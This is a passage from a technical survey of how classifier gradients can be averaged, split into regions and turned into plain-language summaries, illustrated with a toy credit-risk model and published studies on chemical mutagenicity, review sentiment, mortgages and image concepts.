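Stoker also proved that one can obtain an average derivative without differentiating anything. If f is the probability density of the features, then

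E[∂E(y | x)/∂xⱼ] = Cov(ℓⱼ(x), y), where ℓⱼ(x) = −∂ log f(x)/∂xⱼ.

The proof uses integration by parts and requires continuous features whose density falls to zero at the edge of their range. Stoker explains the result intuitively with the uniform shift described above. Shifting every case slightly and then applying the function changes the average outcome by the same amount as leaving the function alone and shifting the density of the cases. If the features are independent and standard normal, ℓⱼ(x) equals xⱼ. The average marginal effect of a feature on a classifier's probability is then the covariance between the two, which an analyst can calculate from a list of inputs and predictions.

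Powell, Stock and Stoker (1989), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients*, extended this by showing that any weighted average of the derivatives is also proportional to β, as long as its scale factor is not zero. They gave more weight to cases in densely populated areas, mainly because this made their estimator easier to analyse. They also explain that estimating the slope at one point takes an extremely large sample, especially with many features, but that the error in an average of many such slopes shrinks much faster as the sample grows.

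A trained classifier's function is known, so its derivatives don't have to be estimated. This work is useful here because it identifies when averaging gradients loses no information about their direction. If the model's output is an always-increasing function F of one weighted sum of the features, all its gradients point the same way and differ only in length. "Risk rises with debt" is then true for everyone or for no one. The credit model does not meet this condition because its logit, u(2 + v), multiplies the two features.

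### Effects that cancel

The average marginal effect of credit lines is exactly zero, so it would be correct to write "If every applicant opened the same number of extra credit lines, the average predicted risk would stay the same." In this group, the average stays at 0.5 however many they open. But it would be false to write "Credit lines do not matter", because going from few credit lines to many raises the predicted risk by 22 percentage points for an applicant with high debt and lowers it by 22 points for one with low debt.

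Scholbeck and colleagues warn of this mistake and argue against summarising a non-linear model by any single average. They prefer a separate average for each part of the feature space where effects are similar. *fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023) provides software for calculating both kinds of average. Before splitting the inputs, however, a program has to detect that effects are cancelling, and two simple statistics can reveal this.

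One is the mean absolute gradient, which drops the signs before averaging:

MAGⱼ = (1/n) Σ |∂p(xᵢ)/∂xⱼ|.

The mean absolute gradient is 0.166 for debt burden and 0.121 for credit lines. Every applicant's derivative for debt is positive, so dropping the signs makes no difference there. For credit lines, the ordinary average is 0 because sizeable positive and negative effects cancel. The mean absolute gradient supports sentences about strength, such as "Predicted risk is sensitive to the number of credit lines", but not about direction. In large networks with noisy gradients, it can also give a high score to a feature with no real effect, because random errors that tend to cancel in an ordinary average add up when their signs are dropped.

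The other statistic is the sign share, the fraction of inputs at which the derivative is positive:

Sⱼ = (number of inputs with ∂p(xᵢ)/∂xⱼ > 0) / n.

When the share is near 1 or 0, one statement about direction fits nearly everyone. The share is 1 for debt burden and one half for credit lines. A similar count exists for image and text classifiers, using nameable concepts instead of single features.

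| Statistic | Debt burden | Credit lines | What a program could write about credit lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect at the average applicant | 0.5 | 0 | "For an applicant with average debt, a few more credit lines leave the risk unchanged." |
| Average marginal effect | 0.166 | 0 | "If everyone had a few more credit lines, the average risk would stay the same." |
| Mean absolute gradient | 0.166 | 0.121 | "The risk is nearly three quarters as sensitive to credit lines as to debt burden." |
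| Sign share | 1 | 0.5 | "More credit lines raise the risk for half of the applicants." |

The sign share counts a derivative of 0.0001 the same as one of 0.2. When many derivatives are close to zero, the share can depend on numerical noise or, in a Gaussian process classifier, on tiny derivatives with misleading signs at the edge of the data. It is safer to count three groups, "rises", "falls" and "hardly changes", and to choose in advance how large a derivative must be to count as a rise or fall. Tree ensembles need the third group anyway, because a small change in the input often leaves their predictions unchanged.

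### Borderline cases count for more

Averaging probability gradients implicitly gives more weight to cases with predicted probabilities near 0.5. For a logistic regression, the derivative of the probability with respect to feature j is p(1 − p)βⱼ. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0475 at 0.95, so the first case gets more than five times the weight. The same holds for any model that ends in a sigmoid function, with the derivative of the logit in place of βⱼ. The formula that Baehrens and colleagues derived for Gaussian process classifiers also contains a factor that is largest where the probability is 0.5.

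In the credit model, the plain average of the logit's derivative with respect to debt is 2. Weighting the applicants by p(1 − p) lowers the average to 1.37, because applicants with few credit lines are closer to the borderline and their logits are less sensitive to debt.

The weighting can even change the direction that a summary reports. Suppose the derivative of the logit with respect to some feature is 1 for 90 applicants with a risk of 0.95, and −2 for 10 applicants with a risk of 0.5. The average derivative of the logit is 0.7, but the average derivative of the probability is −0.007, because 10 decreases of 0.5 outweigh 90 increases of 0.0475. The two derivatives always have the same sign for a single applicant, but their averages can differ in sign. The sign share is 0.9 with either output, so it is useful to report alongside both averages.

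Both averages are valid. A lender who wants to know how the predicted number of defaults would change if the feature increased for everyone needs the average derivative of the probability. The weighting also suits questions about decisions when the threshold is 0.5, because it gives the most weight to borderline applicants, whose labels a small change could alter. It suits them poorly at a threshold of 0.02, as in the insurance example, where cases near the boundary have a weight of about 0.02 and hardly influence the average.

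### Reporting the whole distribution

A program can keep all the derivatives instead of reducing them to a single number. A histogram of them can show two separate groups, a long tail or a cluster at zero. Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and Luo (2015), in *The Sorted Effects Method*, recommend sorting the effects from smallest to largest and reporting their percentiles along with the average. They also derive confidence bands for the sorted effects, which account for the uncertainty from fitting the model to a limited sample. They then compare the cases with the largest effects to those with the smallest, feature by feature. This comparison is already close to a description in words, since it identifies what the most affected cases have in common.

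In *SortedEffects*, Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) applied the method to mortgage applications made in Boston in 1990. They fitted a logit model to predict refusals and estimated the effect of the applicant being Black. Because this feature is binary, they calculated the difference between two predicted probabilities instead of a derivative. On average, being Black raised the predicted probability of refusal by 5.1 percentage points (90% confidence interval 2.1 to 8.1). The effects for individual applicants ranged from 0 to 14 points.

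The 10% of applicants with the largest effects had higher debt-to-income ratios than the 10% with the smallest (0.39 against 0.25) and worse credit histories. Of the most affected group, 45% had been refused, compared with 9% of the least affected. We would expect this pattern from a logit model, where effects are largest for people whose predicted probability is near 0.5. "Being Black raises the predicted probability of refusal by about 5 points" is a fair summary of the average, but it omits that the effect is close to zero for financially secure applicants and more than twice the average for some others.

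A full histogram does not fit in a sentence, so a program can instead state the average effect, the share of effects with each sign, and two percentiles, as in "The increase is 5 points on average and between 1 and 14 points for nearly all applicants." That sentence does not identify which applicants have the large effects.

### Chemicals that cause mutations

Baehrens and colleagues tested gradient summaries on a problem where chemists already knew part of the answer. They used results for 6,512 compounds from the Ames test, a standard laboratory test of whether a substance causes mutations in DNA. With the 142 substructure counts mentioned earlier as features, they trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic. On the other 4,512, the classifier reached an area under the curve of 84%, which means that it gives a randomly chosen mutagenic compound a higher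 probability of being mutagenic than a randomly chosen non-mutagenic one 84% of the time.

They then calculated the probability gradient for each of the 4,512 test compounds and drew a histogram of the derivatives for each substructure of interest. Earlier chemical research had identified toxicophores, substructures that tend to make a compound mutagenic, and detoxicophores, which counteract certain toxicophores. The 142 features included ten toxicophores and five detoxicophores. Nine of the ten toxicophores had mostly positive derivatives, and all five detoxicophores had mostly negative ones. The classifier had been trained without information about which substructures were on either list.

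To test whether someone without these lists could have found the same substructures, Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 features by their average derivative. Nine toxicophores had an average rank of 19, compared with about 71 expected for a random feature. The five detoxicophores had an average rank of 138, close to the highest possible average, 140. The exception was aromatic nitrosamine, a toxicophore at rank 81, whose histogram suggested that the model mostly ignored it. Very few compounds contained this substructure, and too few of those were in the training set for the model to learn its effect. The overall results held across ten more random splits of the data.

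Baehrens and colleagues conclude that their method could have discovered the established knowledge. This is convincing for the detoxicophores but a little generous for the toxicophores. The nine toxicophore features had an average rank of 19, so other substructures ranked among them, and a chemist without the list would have had to investigate those as well. The study also tests both whether the model learned real chemistry and whether the gradients describe the model. Success on both is the simplest explanation of such close agreement, but if the results had disagreed with the chemistry, either the model or the gradients could have been wrong.

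The study also contains a real case of an average that fails for a subgroup. Epoxides, small rings containing an oxygen atom, are among the known toxicophores, and their average derivative was positive. Among compounds containing an epoxide, the derivative was positive for almost all non-steroids but just below zero for almost all steroids, a family that includes many hormones. Chemists had known since 1983 that epoxides do not have their usual effect in steroids. The individual gradients, but not the average, showed that the summary "Adding an epoxide makes a compound more likely to be mutagenic" needed the words "except in steroids".

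The effect of a second toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine, also seemed weaker in steroids, though the difference was less clear. Baehrens and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of this in the pharmaceutical literature, so it was a hypothesis for chemists to test. To find either exception, someone had to think of comparing steroids with other compounds, which the ranking of averages gave no reason to do.

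### A linear rule made from averages

Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, checked averaged gradients against the model itself. He trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 25,000 film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The input was a bag of words, a list that marks each dictionary word 1 if it occurs in the review and 0 if it does not. The network classified 85.4% of the 25,000 test reviews correctly.

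Hechtlinger calculated the derivative of the prediction with respect to every word in every test review and averaged the results for each word. The largest positive averages were for "excellent" (0.096), "great" (0.091) and "perfect" (0.085), and the largest negative ones were for "worst" (−0.160), "waste" (−0.117) and "boring" (−0.105). He then used the averages as a classifier, which adds up the averages of all the words in a review and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. Its labels matched the network's on 24,907 of the 25,000 test reviews, or 99.6%.

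This result was surprisingly good for a rule with one fixed number per word. Hechtlinger concludes that the network had learned an almost linear boundary despite its more complicated structure, and that the average is a reliable estimate of a word's influence.

The first conclusion is well supported for these reviews. Hechtlinger calculated the averages and tested the rule on the same reviews, but each review contributes so little to an average over 25,000 that this probably made little difference. He did not report how often an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same reviews would agree with the network, so it is hard to judge how much of the agreement is due to the gradients and how much to the task being easy.

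The second conclusion does not follow from the first, as the credit model shows. Its averages give the rule "predict default if 0.166u + 0v is above zero", which is the same as "predict default if u is above zero". At a threshold of 0.5, this rule agrees with the model on every possible applicant, but its zero coefficient on v does not mean that credit lines have no influence on the risk. Agreement on labels tests where the boundary is, not whether each word pushes the probability in the same direction in every review. A sign share for each word would have tested that more directly.

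The averages are also approximate because Hechtlinger used derivatives for features that can only be 0 or 1. The average of 0.096 for "excellent" is not exactly how much the prediction changes when someone adds the word.

### Combinations of features

All the statistics so far treat one feature at a time. Some models respond mainly to a combination, such as debt relative to income, and the average gradient outer product can find it. It is the matrix

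G = (1/n) Σ ∇p(xᵢ)∇p(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where the entry in row j and column k is the average product of the derivatives with respect to features j and k. For a direction a, given as a vector of length 1, the probability at x changes at the rate a · ∇p(x) as the input moves that way. The average square of this rate over all inputs is aᵀGa. The direction that makes it largest is the leading eigenvector of G, and the corresponding eigenvalue is the average square itself.

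Suppose a second lender calculates risk as sigmoid(u − w), where w is income. Every gradient and the leading eigenvector are then multiples of (1, −1). The other eigenvector points along (1, 1) and has an eigenvalue of zero, because raising debt and income by the same amount leaves the risk unchanged. A program could write "Predicted risk depends only on the difference between debt and income", which nobody could infer from separate statistics for the two features.

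The matrix does not show whether the risk rises or falls along this direction. Squaring removes the sign, so (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are both eigenvectors. To choose between "rises" and "falls", the program must check the average gradient, which here is positive for debt and negative for income.

For the four applicants of the first lender, the matrix is

G = [0.0285, 0; 0, 0.0203],

with the semicolon separating its two rows. Its eigenvectors are simply the two features. Both eigenvalues are well above zero, so the average square correctly identifies credit lines as important where the average marginal effect was zero. But cancellation has not disappeared completely. For the two applicants with high debt, the leading eigenvector is (0.77, 0.64), an increase in both features. For the two with low debt it is (0.77, −0.64), more debt and fewer credit lines. In the matrix for all four, the products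 of the two derivatives cancel to zero, and both combinations are lost.

If a network has several outputs, *Breaking Data Symmetry* gives a general formula.

*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) defines the matrix as the average of JᵀJ, where J has one row of derivatives for each output. With two classes, the rows are ∇p and −∇p, so the matrix is 2G and has the same eigenvectors as G.

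The outer product can also be used to check Stoker's condition. If a model depends on a single weighted sum, G has only one eigenvalue above zero, and if it depends on a few such sums, G has at most that many. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves a related result for kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a case and the training cases. When the true outcome depends on a few weighted sums, the matrix calculated from the first fitted model recovers the directions that affect the outcome, even though that model captures mainly the simplest part of the relationship. The theorem does not guarantee the same for an arbitrary classifier.

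For neural networks, the evidence comes from experiments. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) propose that training makes each layer emphasise the directions to which the output is most sensitive. If W is the layer's weight matrix, WᵀW should be proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to the layer's input. They trained networks on 121 classification tasks with tabular data and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two matrices. They differentiated the network's output score rather than a probability.

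Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used the matrix to find out what a network had learned from 40,000 photographs of celebrities. The network judged whether a person was wearing lipstick, and was right for 90.79% of the test photographs. The diagonal of the matrix, which contains the average squared derivative for each pixel, was largest around the eyes. To test whether the network relied on the eyes, the researchers replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, and accuracy fell by only 3.66%. When they instead replaced the eye region marked by the matrix, accuracy fell by 27.22%, to slightly above chance.

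The experiment supports the sentence "The lipstick classifier relies more on the eyes than on the lips". Because it changed the photographs, it provides stronger evidence than a plausible picture would. It does not show what about the eyes makes the network predict lipstick. Eye make-up is an obvious guess, but the diagonal can't confirm it, because it contains only squared values and a list of important pixels doesn't identify what they depict.

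## Locating where risk rises and where it falls

In the credit model, the effect of credit lines averages zero because extra lines raise the predicted risk for some applicants and lower it for others. A useful summary would include which applicants are in each group. A program can check whether the effect changes sign across the feature's own values, since an effect may be positive at low values and negative at high ones. It can also search for another feature on which the effect depends.

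### Along one feature

Accumulated local effects (ALE) combine derivatives into a curve that shows where along one feature the prediction rises. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, defines the curve for feature j as

ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | xⱼ = z] dz − c, with z running from the lowest observed value to x,

where f is the model's output and c is a constant that gives the curve a mean of zero. For each value z, the expectation averages the derivative over the cases whose feature j is close to z. The integral adds up these averages, so the curve climbs wherever the average derivative is positive and falls wherever it is negative.

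Apley estimates the curve without calculating derivatives, so the method also works for tree ensembles. He divides the feature's range into intervals with equal numbers of cases, moves each case to both ends of its interval, and averages the differences between the two predictions.

Keeping each case within its own interval matters when features are correlated. An older method, the partial dependence plot, sets the feature to z for every case and averages the predictions, which can create combinations that never occur. *DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) gives an example with two features that always share the same value between 0 and 1. The model returns 1 − x₁ − x₂ while the sum of the features is at most 1, and 0 otherwise. For cases that exist, a small increase in x₁ lowers the output until x₁ reaches 0.5 and has no effect after that, so the ALE curve falls until 0.5 and is then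 flat. The partial dependence curve, (1 − x₁)²/2, keeps falling until x₁ = 1 because it includes impossible pairs such as x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.05.

DALE is a version of ALE for models with derivatives. It averages the derivatives at the observed cases in each interval and multiplies the average by the interval's width. One backward pass per case gives the derivatives for all the features, whereas Apley's estimator needs two predictions per case for every feature. An analyst can also change the number of intervals without running the model again. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under certain assumptions. DALE would produce a flat line for a tree ensemble. With either estimator, intervals that are too wide can average a rise and a fall together. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) used 20 intervals for each feature of a survival model.

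Apley applied ALE to 1994 US census records of 30,162 people, with a tree ensemble that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each of the resulting curves can be described directly in a sentence. The log-odds of earning more than $50,000 rose with age until about 50 and then declined. They rose with working hours up to about 50 a week, most steeply between 30 and 50. They also rose with every step in education, especially from a bachelor's to a master's degree and from a master's to a doctorate.

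Curves for pairs of features are harder to put into words. When weekly hours go from 35 to 80, the curve for age and hours combined falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds, so a program that described this curve alone would wrongly report that long hours lower their chances. The curve shows only what remains after subtracting the separate effects of age and hours. With the effect of hours added back, the log-odds rise by about 0.6 for 75-year-olds and by about 1.4 for 25-year-olds. Apley concludes that the probability rises more for the younger group, but a larger rise in log-odds does not always mean a larger rise in probability. If the 25-year-old started at 2% and the 75-year-old at 27%, their probabilities would rise by about 6 and 13 percentage points, respectively.

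An ALE plot cannot show the two groups in the credit model. Suppose the lender has as many applicants with u = 1 as with u = −1 at every number of credit lines. Their derivatives with respect to v are equal in size and opposite in sign, so they average to zero and the curve for credit lines is flat.

If applicants with high debt tended to have more credit lines, the curve would be U-shaped. Applicants with few credit lines would mostly have low debt, and for them an extra line lowers the risk. A program would write "Risk falls with credit lines at first and then rises", although no applicant's own risk follows that pattern. Apley describes the same effect for the function x₁x₂ when the features are normally distributed with correlation ρ, where the curve is proportional to ρ(x₁² − 1). Apley warns against interpreting the effects of single features in isolation when features interact strongly.

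### One curve per case

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Goldstein and colleagues proposed plotting the derivatives of these curves to detect interactions between features. Scholbeck and colleagues describe the method as smoothing each curve and then estimating its slope at every point. If a feature's effect does not depend on the other features, all its derivative curves coincide.

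For an applicant with u = 1, the derivative with respect to credit lines falls from 0.197 at v = −1 to 0.105 at v = 0 and 0.045 at v = 1. For an applicant with u = −1, the curve is mirrored below zero. The derivative with respect to debt also differs between applicants, and at u = 0 it is 0.25 for someone with few credit lines and 0.75 for someone with many. But all the debt curves stay above zero, so "Risk rises with debt" needs no exception. A summary needs separate statements about direction only when some curves lie above zero and others below it.

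With thousands of cases, the plot becomes cluttered and hard to read. Even when it clearly shows two groups, someone still has to work out what the members of each group have in common.

### Splitting where the effect changes

A regression tree that predicts each case's derivative from the case's features can find and describe the groups automatically. The fitting algorithm tries every feature and cut-off and keeps the split that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the derivatives and their group's mean. It then repeats the search within each group.

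For the four applicants in the credit model, the derivatives with respect to v are −0.197, −0.045, 0.197 and 0.045, and their squared deviations from the mean sum to 0.081. Splitting by credit lines puts two derivatives of equal size and opposite sign in each group, so the sum stays the same. Splitting by debt at u = 0 gives a low-debt group with a mean effect of −0.121 and a high-debt group with a mean of +0.121, and the sum of squared deviations from the group means drops to 0.023. The program can then write a separate statement about credit lines for each group.

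Any cut-off between −1 and 1 would separate these four applicants equally well. The program needs applicants with debt close to average to establish that the effect changes direction at zero. The result also depends on which output the program differentiates. The derivative of the log-odds with respect to v is u, so on that scale the same split removes all the variation, and a program would not split further.

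This criterion responds to any large difference in size, so it may separate effects of 0.1 from effects of 0.5 before it separates effects of −0.02 from effects of 0.02. A program that describes whether risk rises or falls should therefore check the shares of positive and negative effects within each region.

*REPID* (2022) applies the same idea to whole ICE curves. It shifts every curve to a mean of zero so that only the shape counts, then splits the cases into groups with similar shapes. Each feature gets its own set of regions, and a reader may find several sets hard to keep track of. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) reduces the interactions of several features with each split, so that one set of regions can serve the whole summary.

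### Forward marginal effects

Scholbeck and colleagues build their regions from forward marginal effects, which are undivided differences in the prediction. The effect of a step h on case x is

fME(x, h) = f(x + h) − f(x),

where h is zero for every feature that stays the same. The step can change several features at once. In the credit model, an applicant at (−0.5, −1) has a risk of 0.378. Raising debt by 0.25 and credit lines by 2 lowers the risk to 0.321, so the program can write "Slightly more debt together with many more credit lines would lower this applicant's predicted risk by 6 percentage points."

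The step should match the question. For body weight in kilograms, a step of 1 gives the effect of one extra kilogram. When a feature has no natural unit, Scholbeck and colleagues suggest one standard deviation or a percentage of the interquartile range, the range covered by the middle half of the cases. If a step takes a case outside the training data, they shorten the step or drop the case.

A forward marginal effect is exact for the full step, but readers may assume that half the step has half the effect. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a non-linearity measure,

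NLM = 1 − ∫₀¹ [f(x + th) − s(t)]² dt / ∫₀¹ [f(x + th) − m]² dt,

where s(t) is the straight line from f(x) to f(x + h) and m is the mean prediction along the step. A value of 1 means that the prediction changes in a straight line. At 0 or below, the straight line describes the change no better than a constant would.

For an applicant with average debt and many credit lines, at (0, 1), raising debt by 1 increases the risk by 45 percentage points, but the first half of that step already adds 32, and the NLM is 0.76. For an applicant with average debt and few credit lines, at (0, −1), the same step increases the risk by 23 points, with an NLM of 0.99. The summary "Each additional half unit of debt adds about 12 points" would be fair for the second applicant but badly wrong for the first. The NLM can also help to choose the step size, for example by finding the longest step with an NLM of at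 least 0.9.

Scholbeck and colleagues find regions by growing a regression tree on the forward marginal effects, then average the effects within each region. They tested this on functions they had written. The tree for the first feature's effect split on the second feature when the two were multiplied together, but not when they were added. A summary needs this behaviour because only the multiplied features require a sentence with a condition.

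The main example predicts house values in Boston instead of a probability. Adding one room to the average home raises a district's predicted house value by $5,430 on average, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.68. One region contains 113 districts where homes average at most 6.4 rooms and at most 11.4% of residents have low social status. There the average effect is $6,790, the coefficient of variation is only 0.31 and the average NLM is 0.93, so a single sentence describes these districts fairly well.

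Splitting does not always help this much. For a reduction in the crime rate, the effects across all districts had a coefficient of variation of 0.32. This fell to 0.06 and 0.04 in two of the tree's regions, but rose to 0.65 in another, which contained 30 high-crime districts. The average effect in that region was $860 (95% confidence interval $650 to $1,070). Such intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the region were fixed, even though the tree selected it using the same effects.

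A small change in the data can also produce a different tree. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that two different trees can still define similar regions, so this matters only if the regions change. They recommend trees that split only where a statistical test finds a significant difference. An analyst could also repeat the procedure on random subsets of the cases and omit from the summary any region that appears only occasionally.

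### Grouping whole gradients

A program can also cluster cases whose entire gradient vectors are similar. In the credit model, dividing the four gradients into the two tightest clusters separates the low-debt applicants from the high-debt ones, as the tree did. Clustering only assigns cases to groups, so describing a group in words takes another step, such as fitting a tree to predict each case's cluster.

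Baehrens and colleagues show what grouped gradients can reveal, although they grouped them by known species rather than with a clustering algorithm. Their data gave the length and width of the petals and sepals (the leaf-like parts around the petals) of 150 iris flowers. The classifier had to distinguish one species, versicolor, from a single class made up of two others, setosa and virginica. It classified each flower according to its four nearest neighbours in the training data, and misclassified 4 of 50 test flowers. The gradients came from a Parzen window imitation of this classifier.

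Setosa has smaller petals than versicolor and virginica has larger ones, so their gradients towards versicolor pointed in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients over the combined class would mix two opposite reasons for the same label. Describing each species separately avoids this: "Setosa flowers would look more like versicolor to the classifier if their petals were larger, and virginica flowers if their petals were smaller."

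The iris species were known in advance, as was the distinction between steroids and other compounds in the study of mutagenic chemicals. The gradients of setosa and virginica point in opposite directions, so clustering might well have separated them without the species names, but Baehrens and colleagues did not test this.

### Slopes and decisions

The regions so far describe where the probability rises or falls, but a summary of decisions can look very different. At a threshold of 0.5, the credit model's boundary is u = 0, so credit lines change the risk of nearly every applicant but never change a decision.

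At a threshold of 0.3, the number of credit lines can decide whether an applicant is accepted. For an applicant with u = −0.5, the risk falls from 0.378 at v = −1 to 0.182 at v = 1, and the refusal becomes an acceptance at about v = −0.31. Credit lines can change the decision only for applicants with debt between −0.85 and −0.28. Applicants with less debt are accepted and those with more are refused, however many credit lines they have. This whole range is below average, so the correct summary of decisions is "For applicants with moderately low debt, more credit lines can turn a refusal into an acceptance."

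At a threshold of 0.7, the band lies between 0.28 and 0.85, on the high-debt side, and more credit lines can turn an acceptance into a refusal. The model and its gradients are the same in both cases, but the two summaries give opposite directions. A program that writes about decisions therefore has to state the threshold and use gradients from that threshold's boundary.

A summary can also use gradients at the boundary to describe trade-offs between features. At a threshold of 0.3, the boundary passes through u = −0.424, v = 0, where the gradient is (0.42, −0.089). One extra unit of credit lines therefore offsets about 0.21 units of extra debt (0.089 / 0.42). This rate holds only near that point because the boundary is curved.

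### On the way to the boundary

Few real cases lie exactly on a boundary, so a program has to find boundary points. It can start from a real case and repeatedly take small steps along the gradient until the probability reaches the threshold. If the case starts above the threshold, it steps against the gradient instead. From the applicant at (−1, 1), the path to the 0.5 boundary ends at about (0, 0.83), so nearly all the movement is along the debt axis.

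Jin, Garneau and Fletcher (2022), in *Feature Gradient Flow for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, used such paths to study a network that predicts from a scan whether a head and neck cancer will spread to distant parts of the body. The network's inputs are pixels, so they chose three quantities that a doctor could understand and a program could calculate from the image: the tumour's overall brightness, its extent and how elongated it is. Each quantity has its own gradient with respect to the pixels. At each point on the path, they split the network's gradient ∇f into a part ∇f∥, which is a combination of these three gradients, and a remainder at right angles to them. The score for an image is

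F = ∫ |∇f∥|² dt / ∫ |∇f|² dt,

taken along the path from the image to the boundary. It ranges from 0, when the three quantities account for none of the network's sensitivity, to 1, when they account for all of it.

In the same calculation for the credit model, debt accounts for 90% of the squared gradient at the starting point (−1, 1). Its share along the whole path to the boundary is about 98%, because credit lines matter less and less as u approaches zero.

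The data came from 298 patients, of whom 40 developed distant metastases. For each patient, the network received the scan slice that had the largest tumour area, with everything outside the tumour set to zero. Jin and colleagues trained it on 209 patients and tested it on 89. They trained a second network with a reward for aligning its gradient with those of the three quantities. The table gives the average scores on the test images.

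| Quantity | Ordinary network | Network rewarded for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Overall brightness | 0.08% | 0.34% |
| Tumour extent | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Elongation | 0.41% | 0.20% |
| All three together | 14% | 19% |
| Three random quantities | 0.001% | 0.001% |

For the three quantities together, scores at the starting images alone were slightly lower, at 12% and 16%. The reward did not reduce accuracy. Averaged over patients with and without metastases, accuracy was 68.1% for the ordinary network and 68.8% for the rewarded one. The test set probably contained only about a dozen patients with metastases, so these figures are uncertain.

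The three quantities clearly matter more to the network than random ones do, but random quantities are a weak baseline. Other simple image properties with no known link to metastasis would have been a stricter one. For the ordinary network, 86% of the squared gradient remains unexplained, so a fair summary would be "The prediction depends partly on the tumour's brightness, extent and elongation, but mostly on other properties of the image." The three quantities explain 14% together, but their separate scores add up to only 4%. This can happen when their gradients overlap, and it means that the separate scores are not shares of the total.

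The scores also cannot show whether a larger tumour extent raises or lowers the predicted risk, because squaring removes the sign. A program would need the sign of the dot product between the two gradients to describe the direction. A positive product means a small step in the direction of rising risk also increases tumour extent.

Paths to a boundary can leave the range of real cases. From the applicant at (−1, −1), the gradient points towards more debt and fewer credit lines, so the path immediately leaves the scale, which ends at v = −1. Shao and Kersting (2022), in *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models*, correct for this with a second step. Their first step moves a case across the boundary along a gradient. In one example, this turned an image of a handwritten 1 into a shape that looked like neither a 1 nor the intended 7. The second step follows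 the gradient of the data's estimated density towards more typical images, and the result looked like a 7.

A program can describe the difference between the original case and the final one in a sentence about what would have changed the decision. The second step ignores the class, so it could in principle move the case back across the boundary. The program should therefore check the label again before writing the sentence.

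### Few regions or accurate ones

More regions make a summary more accurate but harder to read. One split in the credit model gets the direction right for all four applicants. The effect sizes are still rough, because an average of 0.121 stands for effects of 0.197 and 0.045. Splitting each group again by credit lines would reproduce every size exactly, but the summary would need four statements about credit lines instead of two.

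*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024), a Python package for finding such regions, measures how much each split contributes. The example is a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. One curve per feature, with no regions, reproduces 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. Using different curves for the hour of the day in different regions adds 18.7 percentage points. The main split separates working days, which have two commuting peaks, from other days, which have a single leisure peak. Regions for temperature add another 1.1 points, for a total of 90.2%.

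The package rejected every other split. Dividing the curve for working days into regions would have added 5.5 points by itself, but it added nothing after the curve for the hour was divided, because both splits describe the same interaction. Gkolemis and colleagues also set a minimum gain of 1 point, which excluded humidity and wind speed. For this network, a few conditions provide most of the gain available from regions, and a longer list would mostly repeat them.

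*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) provides a mathematical reason to split where effects vary most. Within a region, the smallest possible mean squared error of a single curve equals the squared spread of the individual effects around their average. Under the usual assumptions of such methods, the error of the whole summary is at most

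d × Σᵢ Σᵣ Pᵢᵣ Hᵢᵣ²,

where d is the number of features, Pᵢᵣ is the share of cases in region r of feature i, and Hᵢᵣ is the spread there. Reducing the spread lowers this limit, although the factor d makes the limit loose for models with many features.

These measures favor accurate sizes, so using them can produce more regions than a summary of directions needs. If the text will only state whether risk rises or falls, the program can stop splitting once the sign share in each region is close to 0 or 1. In Löwe and colleagues' software, the user chooses how many regions to look for and can base that number on how many sentences readers will accept.

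Some conditions are easy to state in words but hard for a decision tree to represent, because the tree splits on one feature at a time. Suppose extra credit lines raise the predicted risk only for applicants whose debt exceeds their income. The dividing line between these applicants and the rest is diagonal, so the tree can only approximate it with a staircase of many small regions. If the analyst adds debt minus income as a feature, the tree needs only one split, and the program can write "More credit lines raise the predicted risk for applicants whose debt exceeds their income."

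## Images and text: gradients along concepts that have names

The lender's features have names, so a program can put their derivatives into a sentence. An image classifier instead receives a grid of pixel values, and a text classifier receives a list of vectors. Even an exact derivative with respect to one of these numbers may give the program nothing useful to write.

Suppose a classifier's probability for "zebra" rises slightly when the pixel in row 112, column 87 gets brighter. In one photograph that pixel shows the animal's shoulder, and in the next it shows grass, so averaging the pixel's gradient over many photographs mixes shoulders with grass. Text has the same problem, because a network represents each word by an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, and the 214th number has no meaning a reader could name.

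A saliency map displays the importance of every pixel as a picture. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) points out that it shows where the model focuses but not what it responds to there, a limitation already seen with the lipstick classifier. People usually want to know which concept mattered to a prediction. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of asking whether it was "glass" or "paper". Answering that with a gradient requires a direction that represents glass.

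### Testing with concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) find such directions inside the network. Each layer turns an input into a list of numbers, its activations, and the later layers compute the output from these. In their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), they look for a direction in one layer's activations that corresponds to a concept, then differentiate the output along that direction.

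To define "striped", an analyst collects a set of photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Neither set has to come from the network's training data. For one test, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The program records the network's activations for both sets at the chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The vector perpendicular to the separating surface, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector v.

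For a photograph x of a zebra, the concept sensitivity is the directional derivative

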